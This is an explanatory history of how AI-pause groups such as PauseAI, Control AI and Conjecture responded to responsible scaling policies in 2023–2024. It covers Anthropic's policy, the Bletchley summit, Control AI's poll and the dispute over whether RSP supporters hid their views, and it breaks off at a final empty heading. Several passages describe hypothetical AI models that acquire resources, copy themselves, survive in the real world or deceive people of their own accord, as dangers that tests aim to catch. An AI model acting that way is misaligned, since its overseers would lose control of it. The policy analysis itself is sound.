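# How groups calling for an AI pause responded to responsible scaling policies, 2023–2024

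## Scaling policies and the pause movement in autumn 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published statement of which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely and when it would stop until its protections improve. Scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy in September 2023.

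Six months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking every AI company to stop training more powerful models. Groups that wanted such a pause now faced companies that promised to pause later, depending on the results of their own tests. Some groups rejected the policies. Others graded them, asked for a different name or drafted rival versions, and a few protested outside the companies' offices. Their responses in 2023 and 2024 also bear on a wider division between safety advocates who work with AI companies and those who press them from outside.

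### How a scaling policy works

Much of the design of responsible scaling policies came from Paul Christiano, who ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and from the centre's testing team, ARC Evals. ARC Evals was preparing to become a separate organisation, now called METR. The team's introduction to the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, appeared on 26 September 2023.

Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer first sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that its current protections could not contain. It then works out what protection each threshold requires, and runs evaluations (tests of whether a model has a given dangerous ability) often enough to catch the ability early. If a model crosses a threshold without the required protection, the developer stops making its models more capable until that protection is in place. ARC Evals also wanted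 accountability, meaning that outsiders should be able to check that the developer had done all this, and the developer should not be able to change the rules hastily or secretly.

ARC Evals used bioweapons as its first example. If tests show that a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, the developer must ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with such a weapon. Until it can ensure this, it may not deploy the model, even internally. The developer must also keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If its security isn't good enough for that, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security improves.

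The other example concerned models that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles without human help. ARC Evals thought that adequate protection against more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict, and that a policy might therefore commit a company to an indefinite pause. The team conceded that the science of evaluation was very new and might not produce tests that catch real danger without constant false alarms.

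Anthropic (2023) turned the outline into specific commitments. Its policy, effective 19 September 2023, covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models by danger into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. It loosely based these levels on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

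| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no risk of catastrophe, like a chess program | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be of practical use; Anthropic placed Claude 2 here | Tests for signs of ASL-3, security against opportunistic attackers, rules on use, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to break; no deployment until expert testers have tried and failed to extract catastrophic help |
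| ASL-4 | Anthropic offered only guesses, such as a model that could survive and copy itself in the real world | A definition, with tests, before the company first trained an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It would also test them every three months to catch gains from later refinements. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model that narrowly missed the trigger would still be short of that level at the next test.

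If a test triggered and the protections for the next level were missing, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. Staff might conclude that the test was too conservative, and would then write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections existed. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

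The company was responsible for all of these judgements, and its board approved any change to the policy. Christiano called the policy a significant step in the right direction, but wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that effective independent oversight of such changes would be better.

Both documents allowed exceptions. ARC Evals suggested that a developer might keep scaling without adequate protections if it believed that other developers' continued scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was narrower. It could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, for instance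 if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI itself could help in the defence. It would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary commercial rivalry did not qualify, and a footnote ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. A reader who regarded the race between companies as the main source of danger could see that ARC Evals' version might release a developer from its commitments when the race was at its worst.

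### The supporters' case

Supporters presented the policies as a first step that companies could take immediately, while regulation would take longer. ARC Evals originally called them "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry, because the two camps could agree on which test results would justify stopping even if they disagreed about how likely those results were. Supporters expected companies to learn in practice which tests and protections worked, and governments to draw on that experience, and on the people who had it, when they wrote binding rules. Christiano held that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation but made it more likely. He thought very good policies, with international coordination, might cut the risk tenfold. A global, lasting and enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would cut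 it further, he thought, but would be politically hard and costly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the boldest case. He had earlier spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted AI development stopped. His *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) welcomed pause advocacy for building public support but criticized it for lacking a coherent policy position. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has in mind some condition for ending it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into their scaling policies. He also argued that companies would give up future gains more readily than present ones, and that early voluntary commitments would give governments something to make compulsory.

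### What the groups wanted

Hubinger's argument works for a pause with a restart condition, but not all campaigners wanted one. The best-known request, an open letter of March 2023, set a minimum term instead. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable halt that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to ensure that compliant systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing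 systems could continue. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and pointed out that the letter contained no method of verification. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

Few of the people closest to the issue wanted a six-month pause for its own sake. That autumn the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports much of the AI safety community, hosted a written debate on pausing. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and reported that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Companies probably needed that long to prepare their next large models anyway. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so progress might jump when the pause ended, and the most careful companies would lose ground to the rest. According to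 Alexander, people had signed the letter to show support for various stronger positions, and the letter was a compromise between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most far-reaching demand, an indefinite stop. He had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of advanced AI, but some years later it turned to making such AI safe. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he explained why he had not signed the letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He wrote that the moratorium was better than nothing, but that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more and a first failure would kill everyone. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs with no exception for governments or militaries, a limit on computing power that would fall over time, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not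 expect any state to adopt these measures.

A scaling policy offers a conditional pause, and the condition determines whether training continues when nobody knows if a model is safe. Under Anthropic's policy, training continues until a test finds a warning sign. PauseAI, a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, instead wanted training above the level of GPT-4 to stop at once and resume only when developers knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In a later version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) set the limit at a trillion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), 10^25 computing operations in training, or any ability expected to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would approve large training runs, and the ban would be permanent if safety proved impossible. PauseAI accepted a role for dangerous-capability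 tests but warned against relying on them fully. Hubinger's phrase therefore left out a disagreement about who should have to prove what before training went ahead, even though both sides could name a condition for resuming.

PauseAI's members mostly held small protests outside AI companies' offices. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, came to lead the US branch, and Joseph Miller, a safety researcher, came to lead the British one. Elmore argued in the autumn debate that safety advocates had focused on companies and regulators and neglected the public, much of which already disliked AI.

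Conjecture was itself an AI company, a London startup led by Connor Leahy, who had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that built open language models. Control AI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture and became the most professional of the campaigns, using advertising and lobbying politicians instead of holding demonstrations. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same circle, attributed the risk of extinction to scaling itself, which left little room for the idea that scaling could be done responsibly.

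Smaller campaigns included Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tried to inform public debate about threats to human survival. Barten and Meindertsma also wrote together about the risks of AI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded another group, Stop AI, in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them organise illegal direct action. Stop AI's members practised civil disobedience and were openly hostile to much of the AI safety community.

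### The Bletchley Park summit

These groups might have ignored an arrangement between a few companies and a testing team. The British government gave it a much larger audience. In September 2023, ahead of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, which the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists with the companies' answers:

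- responsible capability scaling, the government's name for the practice that RSPs describe
- evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- reporting and sharing information about models
- security, including protection of model weights
- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
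- controls on training data

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their safety policies on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which also lists Inflection. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic urged all frontier developers to adopt such policies, hoping for a "race to the top".

The UK Government issued its own guide the same day. Its section on responsible capability scaling described seven practices, including setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to protections at each threshold, and preparing to pause if those protections were missing. The guide was explicitly a set of options and imposed no duties, but it listed the companies' preferred approach first, days before ministers met.

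The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government (2023) described as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI. Donelan chaired a session on how developers should "scale capability responsibly". According to the summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in that session called company policies "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation, and they disagreed about how far anyone should aim to scale at all. In a separate session on loss of control, participants raised the possibility of a pause in some aspects of frontier development. Control AI timed a campaign against the term "responsible scaling" to coincide with the summit.

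### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2024

- **22 March 2023:** date on the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which reached the press on 29 March, the day of Yudkowsky's article in TIME.
- **May 2023:** Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht.
- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic's first RSP took effect.
- **26 September 2023:** ARC Evals published its introduction to RSPs.
- **14 October 2023:** Hubinger published "RSPs are pauses done right".
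- **26 October 2023:** ARC Evals dropped the phrase "pragmatic middle ground" and added that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, after readers had objected.
- **27 October 2023:** AI companies published their answers to the British request.
- **1–2 November 2023:** governments and companies met at Bletchley Park.
- **21 May 2024:** at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds.
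- **15 October 2024:** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the first version; the company revised it again in 2026.
- **December 2024:** the Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies.

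## Control AI's campaign against "responsible scaling" at the Bletchley summit

Leahy and his colleagues at Conjecture set up Control AI in October 2023 to stop governments from endorsing scaling policies. Anthropic had published its policy a month earlier, and ministers were due to meet at Bletchley Park a few weeks later. The group's own account of those weeks, *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, says the leading companies had all settled on policies that looked cautious but would let them make models more powerful "without limits or guardrails". The worry had some basis, since the British government had already put "responsible capability scaling" on the summit's agenda.

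### The campaign in London

Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, directed the campaign. Its website did not name anyone at first. The site's address was just the words "responsible scaling", so people looking for the policies could easily find arguments against them.

The campaign rented a truck that circled Parliament Square playing a video. In the video, Paul Christiano, the main designer of scaling policies, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". On social media the campaign posted a colour-distorted clip of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the style of a political attack advertisement. Some safety researchers thought the video quoted Christiano fairly but might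 lead passers-by to believe that he agreed with the slogan. Others took the truck as a personal attack on him and objected that an anonymous group had made it. After 18 October the campaign's website named Miotti as director.

The slogan was wrong about Anthropic's policy, which contained both checks and limits. A fairer complaint would have been that the company ran the checks itself and nobody outside could enforce the limits. Control AI was also imprecise when it wrote that the major AI companies themselves admitted a 10–25% chance of advanced AI wiping out humanity. Its own policy paper attributes that range only to Amodei, who was speaking of a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

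Other groups were campaigning in the same weeks. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a smaller group, told its supporters that it was putting up a few billboards in London to ask for a pause on scaling, and that Control AI was running a bigger campaign. PauseAI planned a protest at Bletchley Park.

Leahy made the argument in the Guardian on 20–21 October, in *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023). Invited by the government as one of about a hundred guests, he accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the summit. He expected heads of government to agree a style of regulation that let companies go on developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked. He said responsible scaling gave politicians "a framework which looks like something was done", but "the actual policy is nothing". He wanted a complete moratorium on artificial general intelligence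 (AGI), meaning AI that can do tasks at or beyond the human level.

"Nothing" is too strong, because Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training under stated conditions. Leahy's point about politicians is stronger, because a government that has persuaded companies to publish policies can cite them when asked why it has not legislated. At about the same time, he and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused supporters of the policies of hiding their real views. They aimed this argument more at other safety researchers than at ministers.

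### What Control AI wanted instead

Miotti and Akash Wasil, also of Control AI, wrote *Taking control* in October 2023 for the governments going to Bletchley. They objected mainly to where scaling policies put the burden of proof: developers could continue until testers showed that a model already had a dangerous ability, whereas other high-risk industries must show in advance that their plans are safe. They thought it made no sense to wait for proof of danger when the danger was extinction. They also objected that no outsider enforced the policies, that nobody knew what safeguards would contain Anthropic's ASL-4 models, and that no list of dangerous abilities or of tests for them was complete.

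Supporters had already conceded that the tests were immature and that ASL-4 was undefined. Other parts of the critique misread the documents. Miotti and Wasil wrote that a scaling policy need not specify whether a company would pause after finding a dangerous model, but Anthropic's policy did specify this. They also wrote that a company could break its policy at its own discretion if it thought a competitor was too dangerous, which roughly fits ARC Evals' exception but not Anthropic's narrower one. Anthropic had also set its tests to trigger early, so that training would stop before a model became dangerous. This depended on the tests working, which Miotti and Wasil reasonably doubted.

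They made three proposals.

| Proposal | How it would work | What happens under a scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | A single secure, internationally governed institution does all of the most advanced AI research | Each company continues its own research and judges its own compliance |
| Global compute cap | Nobody outside the consortium may train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations | Size alone never stops training; a dangerous ability without matching protections does |
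| Safety evaluations before critical experiments | Above a lower "danger threshold", a developer must first convince a regulator that the risk is acceptably low | The developer may proceed unless its tests give a warning |

A compute cap has a large practical advantage over a scaling policy because a regulator can measure computing power without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. In 2023, only a few data centres could train the largest models. Testers need a model to examine, so they can give a warning only once training is under way. But a cap would forbid a harmless large model and allow a dangerous small one. Developers would also get more capable models from the same computing power as methods improved, so Miotti and Wasil expected the consortium to revise the cap.

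The paper described its starting figure, 10^24, as around the size of ChatGPT, so the cap would have kept companies from training anything much larger than what they were already selling. It cited an old extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, along with GPT-4's exam results and forecasts of human-level AI within a few years. These are reasons for a low cap, but they don't explain why it should be 10^24. The paper also twice warned that setting the threshold too low would let companies build AGI too early, when setting it too high would do that.

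Between the danger threshold and the cap, companies could still train models if they satisfied a regulator. Miotti and Wasil suggested, for example, that a developer might show that it understood how its system reached conclusions, that the system could not deceive people of its own accord, and that bypassing its protections would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where the US regulator sets a numerical limit of 0.1% on the added cancer risk to people living near a reactor. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its parts and from decades of operation. Nobody could do the same for an AI model, and Miotti and Wasil admitted that experts did not know how to demonstrate that one was safe. Until experts learned how, the requirement would in effect have banned all training above the danger threshold.

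The consortium was meant to prevent a race, at least among the states that joined, by having them work on a single project. But rival powers such as the United States and China would have to share control of it, and Miotti and Wasil relied on fairly ordinary diplomatic tools to bring them in: technical expertise for members, restrictions on chip exports to states that stayed out, and sanctions.

They also wanted governments to be able to shut AI down in an emergency and to rehearse doing so, for instance by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Under their timetable, one leading country would impose a national cap, governments would consider a treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year.

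### The YouGov poll

Control AI also wanted to show that voters were on its side, so YouGov surveyed the British public for it on 18 and 19 October. The i newspaper covered the results. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from "rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities", and that 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. It also reported that 78% supported a global watchdog and 8% opposed it.

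The summary gives no sample size and mostly paraphrases the questions. The missing sample size matters little for majorities this large, since even a sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The wording matters more, and it changed as the figures spread. *Taking control* dropped the word "rapidly" and reported that 74% wanted to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Campaign for AI Safety told its readers that 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. But YouGov had asked separately about preventing superhuman AI outright, not merely delaying it, and support for that was lower, at 60%.

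Slowing the growth of AI capabilities was supported by 57% of respondents and opposed by 24%. Support for a treaty ban was slightly higher, although a ban sounds more drastic. Some respondents may have wanted fast progress up to a fixed limit, but more likely the phrase "smarter-than-human" alarmed people in a way that "capabilities" did not. On the technical question of whether companies should have to register large training runs, 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. Control AI read the low number of "don't knows" as a sign of real conviction, but people with no settled view also tend to agree with proposals that sound prudent.

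The poll is good evidence that strict rules on AI would not have offended any party's voters. The item that 74% of respondents supported overall had the support of more than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters, and of more than 70% of both Leave and Remain voters. The poll is weak evidence of how much people cared or what they would have given up for a compute cap. None of the reported questions were about scaling policies, and someone who wanted a watchdog and a register of training runs could also have welcomed those policies as a start.

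### What the summit endorsed

ControlAI later said that its achievements at Bletchley included making AI a front-page topic in Britain. It also said it had "reversed" the endorsement of scaling policies, to the point that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked directly, and had ensured that the communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies. Its list of achievements also included a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk.

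The communiqué, UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention scaling or scaling policies. It does give developers of unusually powerful AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and evaluations, and encourages openness about "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A scaling policy is a plan of that kind plus a promise to stop, so the governments had endorsed something similar but weaker. There is also little sign that Control AI "ensured" the omission. It cites no earlier draft that contained an endorsement, and a text that China, the United States and the European Union all had to accept was always likely to be general. At the time, Control AI complained that the declaration did not mention extinction.

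The claim of a reversal is less well supported. On 27 October the UK Government presented responsible capability scaling as a new framework for managing risk, and Anthropic said it was "heartened" that the government had advocated it. According to the chairs' summaries from the UK Government, participants at Donelan's session on 1 November credited companies with "significant progress" on such policies and wanted improved versions in place within months. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants welcomed the government's guide and urged all frontier developers to publish more such policies. A week after the summit, a minister still counted the companies' publications among the government's achievements, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). The government expected regulation to follow, but this was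 not a defeat for the policies' main supporters, because they expected it too.

Control AI gives no date or quotation for Sunak's refusal to use the term "responsible scaling", which makes it hard to check. Even if he avoided the phrase, he defended the voluntary approach that Control AI had set out to discredit in his answers to reporters at the close of the summit. Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* quotes his defence: "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster." He accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

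On extinction, The National (2023) quotes Sunak as saying on 2 November that AI might pose "a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". He added that people in the industry disagreed and that nobody could be certain, and he had advised the public not to lose sleep over it. His government had taken an interest in such risks before Control AI existed. It had announced the summit in June, and the chair of its AI taskforce, the investor Ian Hogarth, had published an article in the Financial Times that year calling for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down.

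The summit's records include some ideas similar to what Miotti and Wasil proposed. The UK Government's chair's summary lists a suggestion for later meetings that governments might sometimes presume models dangerous until developers proved them safe, and make them pass "gates" before release. Participants in the session on science concluded that the burden of proof should stay with the companies selling AI. These ideas are closer to *Taking control* than to a scaling policy, although the proposed gates applied to releasing models, not training them. Control AI was far from the only advocate of the idea. DW's *AI* (2023) reported from the summit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted developers to prove that their models were safe before building them. Ministers trusted him to lead an international scientific report on the risks.

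Distrust of self-regulation was also widespread. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, a government adviser, told the BBC before the summit that leaving regulation to the companies would be like asking the tobacco industry to stop smoking. The opposition Labour Party called for binding rules. During summit week, Jack Stilgoe wrote in *Figuring on Biggering* that responsible capability scaling could not be trusted to assess risk honestly.

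The summit was "insufficient" by the standard Miotti and Wasil had set for it in *Taking control*. Because they set that standard in advance, it is a stricter test than the later list of achievements. *Taking control* defined an "adequate" summit as one where governments acknowledged that continued development posed a risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit scaling. An "insufficient" one would endorse voluntary measures and let companies govern themselves. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but set no limits and did not mention extinction. Governments did secure a plan for state-led testing of new models before release, which scaling policies lacked, but companies joined it voluntarily and could train any model before it was tested.

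### From Seoul to Westminster

The second summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, around the time Miotti and Wasil had wanted governments to consider their treaty. Instead, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu AI in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below those thresholds.

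These were scaling policies under another name. The companies set their own thresholds, and no government undertook to enforce them. Control AI may have helped make "responsible scaling" an awkward phrase for politicians, but it did not slow the spread of the practice, which went from one company's policy in September 2023 to promises from sixteen companies eight months later. By then Control AI had moved on to campaigning against deepfakes, the realistic fake images and recordings that AI can produce. That campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024, and a ban on deepfakes had been the most popular measure in Control AI's poll.

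ControlAI later resumed campaigning on the most advanced AI, this time by briefing parliamentarians and asking them to sign a statement. In March 2025 it launched its Direct Institutional Plan to make the case against superintelligence to lawmakers. Its demands now included steps that the British parliament could take on its own. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), based on a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults that January, found 74% in favour of turning Britain's AI safety institute, a product of the Bletchley summit, into a regulator, and 71% in favour of licensing. Support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI was 60%, the same as for the treaty in 2023, though the question was different.

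ControlAI (2025) reports that 90 British politicians had backed the statement by 11 November 2025. The statement acknowledges a threat of extinction from AI and supports binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Signing it did not commit anyone to vote for a particular bill, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members.

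## Conjecture's charge that supporters of scaling policies hid their views

Control AI aimed its campaign at ministers. In the same month, two of the people behind it, Leahy and Alfour (2023), criticized other safety researchers. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they wrote that people who privately wanted AI progress to stop were lying by publicly backing scaling policies instead.

### The argument

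Leahy and Alfour based the charge on conversations about pauses with safety researchers, investors, business contacts and politicians. They did not say who these people were or how many had told them the same thing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many safety researchers privately think that in a saner world all work towards AGI would already have stopped.
2. They also think a stop is infeasible, and that asking for one would make people take them less seriously. In public they therefore back something that looks achievable, such as scaling policies, and say little about a stop.
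3. Politicians and journalists conclude that most experts see an acceptable way to go on scaling.
4. A stop then looks like a fringe demand. It becomes less feasible, and anyone who still calls for it pays a higher price.

If this is right, the researchers' belief that a stop is infeasible helps make it infeasible. Leahy and Alfour told anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window (the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable to discuss) that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

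They said this had happened to them. People had often told them that they were in the minority and that most of the safety community, especially the part close to the funder Open Philanthropy, did not want to stop. They named Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares as the clearest exceptions. "The loudest silence", they wrote, came from Christiano, whose policies others were using to "safety-wash" scaling, or make it look safe.

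Leahy and Alfour wanted the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world all AGI progress should stop, and that without a stop there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the AI companies, and any company leaders who agreed, would repeat the message. The community could then work openly against organisations that kept racing. Leahy and Alfour believed that this would gain more time than any scaling policy.

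### Why they called it lying

The researchers Leahy and Alfour had in mind avoided saying anything false, but the two did not accept this as a defence. They counted "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" as lying, whatever the speaker intended. By that definition, a speech containing only true sentences can still be a lie if it misleads the audience about what the speaker thinks.

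Leahy and Alfour also made a harsher accusation, that people were "lying for personal gain" if they spoke mainly to give a false impression of their beliefs and did so to gain influence. Such people usually say they will use the influence well. Leahy and Alfour replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had ties to the safety community, and that the time left before AGI kept getting shorter. They thought people should be honest even when honesty seemed to raise the risk of disaster, because deception does more damage than the deceiver expects. They argued that it misleads potential allies and that junior people copy what leaders do.

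Some readers objected that leaving something out is not lying. One of the two replied in *On lies and liars*, which defines a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Under this definition, people can lie by accident, and lying is sometimes right, for instance when a murderer asks where your friend is. Accusing someone of lying in this sense is much milder than accusing them of lying for personal gain, which requires evidence about their motives.

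The follow-up also describes honest people who join a dishonest group, accept its well-rehearsed answers and unknowingly spread its lies. This does happen, but if it counts as lying, supporters of scaling policies who sincerely deny hiding anything cannot clear themselves.

### The complaint about Amodei

Leahy and Alfour complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They reported him accurately. On Logan Bartlett's podcast on 6 October, Amodei explained the policy by contrasting two extremes: people who wanted to build and release AI as fast as possible, and people who found it frightening. He described pausing, either indefinitely or for a set time, as the "most extreme version" of the second view. He said he had some sympathy with the fear, but that the extreme position "doesn't make much sense to me either".

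The description was unfair to the March open letter, which had asked for only a six-month pause. But Amodei said publicly that he disagreed with a pause, and Leahy and Alfour offered no evidence that he privately supported one.

They had a similar complaint about ARC Evals' phrase "pragmatic middle ground". Claiming the middle ground implies that the people on either side should move towards it, though ARC Evals had not called them extreme. Another critic of the phrase compared it to bargaining with a would-be killer over how many limbs he may take. Not every supporter of the policies dismissed the campaigners. When a reader made much the same complaint to Hubinger, he replied that he was "really happy" to see people pushing for strong demands and wanted to help make them more concrete.

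### The replies

The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many safety researchers read, came from a commenter others called Daniel. He accused Leahy and Alfour of relying on too broad a definition of lying, since most people would call the behavior they described misleading, or at most a lie by omission. He also thought they were treating support for a second-best policy as dishonest. He wrote that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass.

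Daniel was right that backing a second-best policy is not deceitful. But he added that someone campaigning for a $15 minimum wage must not be dishonest about wanting $20 when the subject comes up elsewhere. Leahy and Alfour were complaining about people who, by their account, failed to meet that condition and fumbled when challenged about their silence. Another weakness of the comparison is that $15 is most of the way to $20, whereas Leahy and Alfour thought that scaling policies led away from a stop by persuading people that scaling could continue.

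A different reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy, or on the companies' safety teams, believed the statement in the imagined press release. If they did not, they had nothing to confess, and the demand for honesty could lead people to treat real disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour had no good answer to this. They wrote that proving them wrong was "very easy", because anyone who thought progress should stop could say so in public. But someone who does not think so cannot honestly say it, and his silence looks the same as concealment.

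A reader with experience of animal advocacy argued for compromise. This reader thought other social movements would have achieved nothing if they had refused to work within politics or to start from people's existing views. The reader added that an uncompromising demand works best when there is already wide agreement on the goal, and that AI safety was much further from that than the climate movement. Another person replied that a threat to everyone's survival was different from a request to help others, and suggested that Leahy and Alfour might be useful as a "radical flank", a group whose stronger demands make moderate ones easier to accept.

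The history of social movements is a reason to settle for less, but not a reason to hide what one would have preferred. A union can announce that it wants a 10% rise and then accept 6%. Leahy and Alfour needed to show that supporters of scaling policies had kept quiet about the policies they would have preferred.

### How much evidence there was

Conjecture's argument depends partly on whether concealment counts as lying, which is a question of definition and ethics. The rest depends on facts: what researchers privately believed, whether they said something different in public, what listeners concluded, and whether this made a stop less likely.

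Leahy and Alfour's only evidence of what supporters privately believed came from their own conversations, and nobody produced a survey. Another advocate of stricter policy remembered hearing from people in AI governance that the pragmatists supported strong regulation but could not yet say so. This fits the charge, but it is second-hand, and supporting strong regulation is much weaker than supporting a complete stop.

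The best-documented example of understatement came from a company leader. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. When another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world". The forum reader who recalled this exchange called Altman's response a lie of omission. The response was at least evasive, but it does not show that Altman wanted AI development to stop.

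ARC Evals provided some evidence about what listeners concluded. On 26 October the team rewrote its introduction to scaling policies, and METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried people might think the team was content with scaling policies in place of regulation, or that it thought conditional pauses could replace an immediate, dependable worldwide one. The team also weakened other claims. It had originally written that adopting a policy should reliably signal that a developer "will in fact" notice when scaling became too dangerous, but changed this to say that adoption should "ideally" be a reliable signal of how likely the developer was to notice. The footnote does not mention Leahy and Alfour, and a worry about misunderstanding does not prove that any politician misunderstood, but the team thought the risk serious enough to change the page within a month.

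The claim that the researchers' silence made a stop less feasible had the least evidence. Control AI's own poll had found majority support among the British public for a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, so the public had not needed safety researchers to speak up first. Ministers may have needed them to, since they rely more on expert advice. Christiano predicted roughly the opposite, that scaling policies would make strict rules easier to pass, but in October 2023 he could not prove this either.

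### What Christiano said about a pause

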